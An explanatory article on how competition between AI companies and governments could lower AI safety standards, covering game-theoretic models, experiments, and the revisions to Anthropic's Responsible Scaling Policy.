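# The race to the bottom on AI safety standards

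## Why competition could lower AI safety standards

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its safety standards because others have done so or because it expects them to. The phrase usually describes governments that loosen their rules to attract business, but writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also apply it to companies. The opposite is a race to the top, in which competitors raise their standards to win customers, staff or influence.

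A classic account of such a race concerns American company law. In *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee*, a 1933 US Supreme Court case about Florida's licence fees for chain stores, Justice Louis Brandeis described how states had dropped their limits on the size and powers of corporations in a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Brandeis thought the big industrial states still saw merit in the limits but had come to regard them as futile, because smaller states were selling looser charters to collect fees, and a company could take one and keep trading where it always had. New York relaxed its law in 1890 after companies had begun incorporating in New Jersey. Two years later, its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, reasoning that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey.

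Competition may lead AI companies to cut testing and other safety work to release products sooner, and states to cut regulation to keep or attract an AI industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups both under "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states racing for advantage become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. One anonymous expert in the survey linked the two, saying that race dynamics lead to more lobbying for deregulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, because other people bear much of the harm. It also says that countries face a trade-off between building AI quickly and building it safely, particularly if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable measures.

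AI companies have voiced this worry themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI, in its Charter, expresses concern that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

### Why caution can cost an AI company more than it earns

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), whose three authors all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, argues that competition could lead AI companies to lower their safety standards. The paper defines responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, based on evidence most people would accept. That means testing a system, studying its likely effects on society, delaying a release while doubts remain, and sometimes abandoning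 a project. This work takes money and time. It can also reduce performance, as when a maker caps the speed of a self-driving car, or revenue, as when a company declines to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

Firms in most industries bear such costs because they face outside pressure to do so. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, or pay less for them. Courts make firms compensate the people they injure, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell and colleagues argue that all of these pressures are weaker for AI.

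Customers can penalize a company for unsafe products only if they can recognize the danger. Airline passengers cannot check aviation software, and buyers of complex machine learning models are no better able to judge safety, since even specialists struggle to explain how a neural network reaches its decisions. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but that leaves them and everyone else at risk in the meantime, and some failures may be irreversible. Companies may not know how risky their systems are either, and an overconfident company will underinvest in safety without intending to.

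Liability law has trouble with externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the one who causes them. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants, who did not buy it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that a court could hardly hold any one company responsible. The damage from a disaster could also exceed what the company and its insurer can pay. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has little financial reason to treat a catastrophe costing a hundred times its assets as worse than one that would just bankrupt it.

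Regulation might fill these gaps, but in 2019 very little of it dealt with AI, and Askell and colleagues expected it to be hard to write because regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology. AI systems can also act faster than people can respond, as trading algorithms do in a flash crash. They also thought companies could generally relocate easily, so a strict national law might lead states to compete with each other instead of making companies more careful.

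A company with no rivals would also face these weak incentives, but competition adds a first-mover advantage, the extra gain from being first. The first company to market can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals. Each month of extra testing puts those gains at risk.

A race to the bottom starts when one company cuts its safety work to move faster. Its chance of finishing first goes up and everyone else's goes down, so the others cut too. They may do this even before the first company cuts, because they expect it to. If all of them cut, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues, drawing on a formal model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, think the process could continue until winning is barely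 worth it. OpenAI's companion post, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), describes a hypothetical company with a strong image recognition model that its engineers have not properly evaluated in real conditions. Fearing that a competitor will take its niche, the company releases the model and hopes that limited in-house tests have caught the serious faults.

Drug makers also benefit from moving fast, yet they do not generally race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug makers pay for a larger share of the harm their failures cause. Together these forces raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. But in a footnote they acknowledge other explanations that could also apply to AI. Building a big lead may not be the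 best strategy in a technology race, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety unattractive. The comparison with drugs therefore does not prove that competition will lower AI safety standards, but anyone who expects AI companies to behave like drug makers needs to explain what will play the role that regulators and courts now play for drugs.

### A game with two companies

Askell and colleagues classify the race as a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Some collective action problems benefit the public, such as a price war that lowers prices for customers. A race to the bottom on safety is more like pollution, because it harms outsiders as well as the competitors. Here, "cooperating" means keeping safety investment at an acceptable level, and "defecting" means falling below that level to move faster.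 Companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else.

The model has two companies, each of which chooses once. For either company there are four possible payoffs:

- a, if both companies are careful
- b, if it is careful and its rival is not
- c, if its rival is careful and it is not
- d, if neither is careful

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the rival will be careful. The company cooperates when the expected value of being careful is the larger one:

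pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Moving everything to one side gives p(a − c) + (1 − p)(b − d) > 0, where a − c is the gain or loss from being careful when the rival is careful, and b − d is the gain or loss from being careful when the rival is careless. The left side increases if a or b rises, or if c or d falls. It usually increases with p too. Askell and colleagues name these five factors, and OpenAI illustrated them with cases mostly from other industries.

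| Factor | Change in the game | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose the resources they put into safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to exchange methods |
| Low exposure | b rises | Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that kept using it was no threat to them there |
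| Low advantage | c falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard does not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | d falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry created and funded its own private inspectorate |

Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each get 3 if both are cautious (a = 3) and 1 if both are careless (d = 1). If only one is careless, it gets 4 (c = 4) and the cautious one gets 0 (b = 0). For a company that expects the other to be cautious with probability p, the expected value of caution is 3p, and that of carelessness is 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Carelessness is better by 1 whatever p is, so greater trust would not give either company a reason to be cautious, even though both would prefer 3 each to 1 each.

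Suppose a company that undercuts a careful rival incurs a penalty of 2, so that c falls from 4 to 2. Carelessness is then worth p + 1, and caution is the better choice once p exceeds 1/2. If b also rises to 0.5, perhaps because some customers stay with the careful company even when it comes second, caution is worth 2.5p + 0.5 and is the better choice once p exceeds 1/3. A fine on carelessness that applied regardless of what the rival did would have a stronger effect than either change, because it would lower both c and d by 2. Even with b back at 0, caution would then be worth 1 more than carelessness at every value of p.

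In other industries, liability and regulation reduce what a company can gain by cutting corners, and customers who pay extra for safe products increase what it can gain by being careful. A close race makes cutting corners more attractive, because a company that is level with a careful rival has more to gain from it, and each company knows this about the other. Disagreement about the danger also makes cooperation harder. A company that sees little risk is tempted to cut corners, and a more cautious competitor that realises this will think it less likely that the company will be careful. Distrust can then feed on itself, since a company that visibly loses confidence in another gives the other a reason to lose confidence in return. Trust can build in the same way.

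The rule about trust does not hold in games where a careful rival makes carelessness more tempting. In those games, which Askell and colleagues set aside, a higher p makes cooperation less likely.

They also acknowledge other limits of the model. It depends on a first-mover advantage, which may be weak or absent because later entrants can build on the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clear. Some of the business research they cite finds that entering later is often better. They therefore offer the paper as "an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios", not a forecast. The model also treats profit as companies' only motive, which they do not believe, and they worry that treating companies this way could help make it true.

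The model also oversimplifies the choice companies face. Real companies can invest more or less in safety, may fall short without meaning to, and may not be able to tell whether a competitor has kept its word. Real races also last for many rounds, so a company can reward a careful rival or retaliate against a careless one, which makes cooperation easier than a single-round game suggests. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, with little time for anyone to respond.

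### When states compete over rules

In *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, asked whether governments would also race to the bottom. She presented an earlier version in November 2019, a few months after the OpenAI paper. China, the European Union and the United States had all announced that they aimed to lead in AI, and critics feared that governments would compete by regulating as little as possible. Smuha defines the bottom as a situation in which the pursuit of AI leads governments to leave people unprotected from its risks, and the top as one in which people are appropriately protected and still get the benefits. She adds that where a country places the top and bottom depends on its values.

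Regulatory competition, in which states use lighter, stricter or better-designed rules to attract business or to set the standard others follow, need not end badly. The economist Charles Tiebout developed the idea in the 1950s for towns, which compete for residents through their local policies. People move to the place that suits them, and governments learn by trial and error what works. From the later literature Smuha draws five conditions for this happy result, and she tests AI against each:

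1. Many separate governments hold the power to make rules. AI meets this condition, since no international body could bind states on the subject.
2. Information about how well each set of rules works is free and open. In theory it is accessible, but in practice the rules are so complex that those who can afford specialist lawyers have a large advantage.
3. Governments can change course quickly when a better rule appears. States are slower than towns, and the EU needs cooperation among 27 members.
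4. People and companies can move cheaply to the regime they prefer. Many AI companies depend on factories or on huge energy and data infrastructure, and company law and immigration law add further obstacles.
5. One state's rules do not impose large costs on other states. A government may feel little need to control AI that harms only foreigners, such as tools for cyber-attacks or election meddling. It may also not value something that its neighbours do, privacy for example, or may overlook slow damage to the environment.

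Smuha doubts that the conditions hold and says that good empirical evidence is missing. Lancieri's *AI regulation*, written after the launch of ChatGPT, still described the strategic behaviour of countries and companies over AI rules as an overlooked area.

If she is right to doubt the fourth condition and companies cannot easily move, states benefit less from competing for them, but governments also have less to fear from passing strict laws because the companies' threat to leave is weaker. Askell and colleagues assumed that relocation is easy. The corporations Brandeis described could escape New York law by filing papers in New Jersey without moving their business, but a data centre is much harder to move. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who has called the regulatory race to the bottom a myth, argues that the theory wrongly assumes that regulations in general cost firms enough to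 make them leave, that states listen only to investors, and that no state's market is big enough to give it bargaining power. Under the fifth condition, however, a state that exports its risks has a reason to under-regulate even if no company ever threatens to move.

Smuha also describes how competition can raise standards. Suppose country A regulates AI first. Its own companies must learn to comply. Companies in country B that want to sell in A must comply too, which adds a cost that B's purely domestic companies avoid, so they lobby their own government for similar rules. By the time B adopts them, A's companies have already paid to comply and A has set the standard. A gains this first-mover advantage only if its market is large and open to foreign sellers.

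Her model case is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which other countries imitated partly because they valued privacy and partly because their companies wanted access to some 500 million European consumers. Critics replied that the law was putting Europe further behind the United States and China in AI. The mechanism also depends on exporters lobbying for stricter rules at home, whereas the expert in the 2026 survey had in mind lobbying for looser ones. Both pressures can exist at once, and we can't tell from the theory which is stronger.

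Based on evidence from 2019 and 2020, Smuha thought the feared race to the bottom had not fully materialised. Instead, she saw different states' rules becoming more alike. Governments had begun to treat public trust as something an AI industry needs, and she cites a Capgemini survey in which consumers said they would spend more with companies that ensure ethical AI. Japan, Canada, China, Singapore and others had published ethics guidelines. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted common principles in May 2019, and the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, endorsed a set based on them a month later. Rivalry continued in the bodies that write technical standards, where each power pushed its own model. This evidence is fairly weak support for optimism, because consumers may not spend as they say they would and governments can sign guidelines that nobody enforces.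 Smuha acknowledges this when she calls her own optimism cautious.

Convergence could also lower standards, because countries with different values may agree only on the safeguards that the least protective of them will accept. The agreement could then weaken protection elsewhere. Smuha therefore supports a shared standard only if it adequately protects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law and leaves each country free to adopt stronger protections at home.

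Such an agreement might not last, either, because it would depend heavily on political stability among the states that made it. Concrete, binding rules with an enforcement mechanism would be more likely to last than vague or voluntary ones, but states can break even binding rules, especially where they put sovereignty first, as in military uses of AI. Sanctions and pressure at home and abroad would make a breach less likely. When Smuha wrote, a worldwide agreement on binding rules was still far off.

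Smuha gives two reasons against complete uniformity, even if states could achieve it. Regulators understood AI's effects poorly, so a mistake in a common rule would apply everywhere, with no alternative approach to reveal it. A rule designed around rich countries also may not suit poorer ones, whose jobs are often easier to automate. Smuha favours "co-opetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition. Countries would share common rules where weak regulation in one would harm others, and experiment with their own rules elsewhere. She leaves sorting AI's many uses into those two groups to later research.

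## What formal models and experiments show

In the two-company game of Askell and colleagues, each company makes a single choice between being careful and being careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that allows any number of competitors and any level of safety. A journal published the paper in 2016, and economists still compare newer models with this one.

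### How much safety a race leaves

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

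Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader chooses complete safety.

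Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
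| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other. It is also safer when µ is higher, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by dropping precautions. Extra teams usually add danger, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

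Surprisingly, the 2013 paper "Racing to the Precipice" finds that the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. The paper described AI researchers at the time as close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That description fits less well now that companies release models anyone can test.

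The percentages depend on the assumed spread of capabilities, so only the direction of each effect could carry over to real companies. Even the direction depends on the strong simplifying assumption that each team sets its safety level once and cannot change it when it sees what the others do.

### When companies can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that simplification. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap widens. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability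 and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

The companies can race at full speed or pace, which here means slowing down so that safety research keeps up. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous endless racing is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. Either company could abandon a pacing arrangement, race forever and come out ahead.
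- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Even a company whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle range. If the companies start level with each other and with safety research, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit to each and racing together is worth 0.345, so both prefer to pace. But a company slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and 0.345 if it races at once, so it prefers to race. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the two-company game once carelessness carries a penalty.

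Faster safety research and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain. But if safety research starts too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that companies hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. A company that secretly races can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the delay is, and when the hazard is high, pacing can survive any delay.

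This appears to contradict the older model, in which knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The two models differ in what the information reveals and what companies can do with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability is a matter of luck, and a team learns it before making its only choice. The team can use the information to decide how much safety to give up, but it comes too late to deter anyone. In the 2026 model, capability is the sum of a company's past speeds, so seeing a rival's capability shows whether it has been racing. The company can still respond, and the prospect of that response holds the rival back.

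Disclosure by real companies could have both effects, since the same test results would show a follower how close it is and reveal whether a company had sped up. Which effect is stronger would depend partly on how quickly companies can react.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that faster information can hurt even when companies can respond. In their model, a company that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so the danger ends once both companies have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, at least as far as a monopolist would go and no further than a company would go if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop.

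If the news travels slowly enough, however, neither company may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. In the paper's numerical example, this happens only if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average, while a race that never stops leads to disaster after 1 unit on average.

The example changes if each company believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. If news of a stop takes somewhat more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the companies can still keep to a common stopping date, although racing to disaster is also an equilibrium. If the delay is shorter than about 2.3, the common date fails because each company would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster, unless the delay is below about 0.56, which is short enough to make it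 worthwhile for a company to stop first and count on a rational rival to follow.

Both models cover only disasters that would wipe out the companies' own profits, so a biased product or a slow loss of public trust would give the modeled companies no reason to hold back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the companies also cannot cut safety research, because it advances regardless of what they do. The model is therefore about the speed of development, which is only part of the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described.

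### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much faster competing companies advance AI than they would under a rule that limits all of them at once. The model follows three companies from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and slower progress gives safety research more time.

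The companies speed up for two reasons. The first is that they are competing for a commercial prize. A company a year ahead of two rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with one in three if all three are level. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three stand to gain, but each considers only its own third of the danger its speed adds.

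Gan compares the forces by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce total hazard before a company will accept it. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, which just makes up for getting the rewards a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, because the hazard externality adds 0.005 and the contest adds 0.075.

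| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The two forces are harder to separate than the table suggests, because the effect of removing each one depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

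These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model calculates how much difference a common rule makes, and that result depends on further assumptions. One is that safety knowledge keeps building up during a delay. Otherwise, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone. Another is that the danger ends when the period does. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average.

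One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single company cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as if the same limit bound all three companies.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, and concludes that the accord will not slow the race because each company remains free to choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the companies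 would respond by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. The model does not cover how well the accord's monitoring would work.

The number of companies matters here too. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. But if every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some work private. The model also leaves out the help that publication would give foreign rivals.

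### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies in a race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, or the two split it if they tied.

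A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56% of choices from the second round on were Unsafe in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

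The researchers then did an exploratory search for other patterns, which gives weaker evidence because they chose these tests after seeing the data. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player in an average position who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move was associated with roughly 80% higher odds of playing Unsafe. The association was weaker in the type of statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

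The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to play Unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant only when the analysis also included the player's first move (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 without it). When a player had just played Unsafe, being ahead was instead estimated to make another Unsafe move more likely.

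The experiment fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. It cannot show that competition causes carelessness, because every participant had a rival. It also leaves out harm to others, since only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback. Real companies, which bear only part of the harm they cause, may have less reason for caution than these players did.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the average share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, and people chose it 56% of the time. People varied widely in how they played, while most of the models kept to a few patterns. The rival's last move was the best predictor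 of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players.

The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the player. Telling a model that it represented a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether models understood the game, but only with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move.

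In races with three to five players, the two language models tested did not become steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew. This is weak evidence against the formal models' warnings about extra competitors, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. The results cannot show how company executives would decide. They could be more directly relevant if companies let AI agents make such decisions, but those agents would need testing on the actual task, since even a change of wording altered how these models played.

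## What AI companies and governments have done

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a promise to stop developing more powerful AI whenever it could not keep the risk acceptably low. It said its competitors were the main reason. The case is unusually well documented because the company published both the promise and its reasons for withdrawing it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

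In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first safety framework, meaning a published policy in which a company states which dangers it tests its models for and what it does when a model shows them. Anthropic listed levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. The company promised to pause training and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

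Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides safeguards into two groups. Anthropic plans to carry out the first group whatever its rivals do. The second is more demanding and consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI, compares the old and new policies.

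| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more capable model | Anthropic pauses | No general promise to pause |
| Rivals lack similar safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and does more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| A hostile state might steal a model | Strong security is a requirement at higher levels | Strong security is a recommendation to the industry |
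| A model could do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | This threshold no longer exists |

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe. A year later it widened the exception to cover any rival about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

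Before 2026, Anthropic could relax its standards only if it showed that a rival was careless. Under its 2026 policy, it has to do more only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, so the new policy favors going ahead in doubtful cases where the old one favored caution.

An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could double the pace of AI progress:

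- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

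These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation where the theory predicts the most trouble. In terms of the two-company game, Anthropic has promised to cooperate once it is nearly certain that the others will. If every company adopted this policy, all of them could stay careless while each waited for evidence about the others.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps all three. Anthropic has added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves those decisions to the company.

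The appendix may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told the US securities regulator it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic intends that threshold to reflect its definition of a highly capable model. But the first commitment also requires clear evidence of a lead, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

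### The defense and the critics

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, which is one way Askell and colleagues thought a race to the bottom could start.

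Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. The company often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. Governments had also moved slowly. The research organization RAND describes its highest security standard, aimed at the most capable hackers, as "currently not possible" to meet.

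Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept much of this defense. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, and they had doubted that it would ever pause. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger costly measures or a pause. The new policy replaces some requirements with public goals, and Anthropic has met at least one of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule.

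Even so, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking the old promise would have embarrassed the company. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, accuses Anthropic in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) of abandoning its promises while leading the race toward AI that improves itself.

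OpenAI had already written its own competitor clause. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, which means its minimum level of protection still depends on how that developer behaves.

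Evidence that companies have cut their safety work comes mostly from insiders, not from clauses of this kind. In the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Criddle (2025) reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Her sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient testing.

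### Whether companies also race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom, but argues that a race to the top can counteract it. Companies can adopt each other's published safety techniques, and they compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim and gives no figures. He also concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

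The spread of safety frameworks is his best evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. But competition may not be the only cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments, to publish such frameworks. Publishing a framework is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a model because of one.

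The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of experts to grade companies and gives a rough measure of change over time. Between the first edition in December 2024 and the third a year later, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. The institute changed its criteria between editions, which may explain part of the rise. All three editions predate Anthropic's change of policy.

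Actions that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence than grades. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files needed to run it, from theft. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

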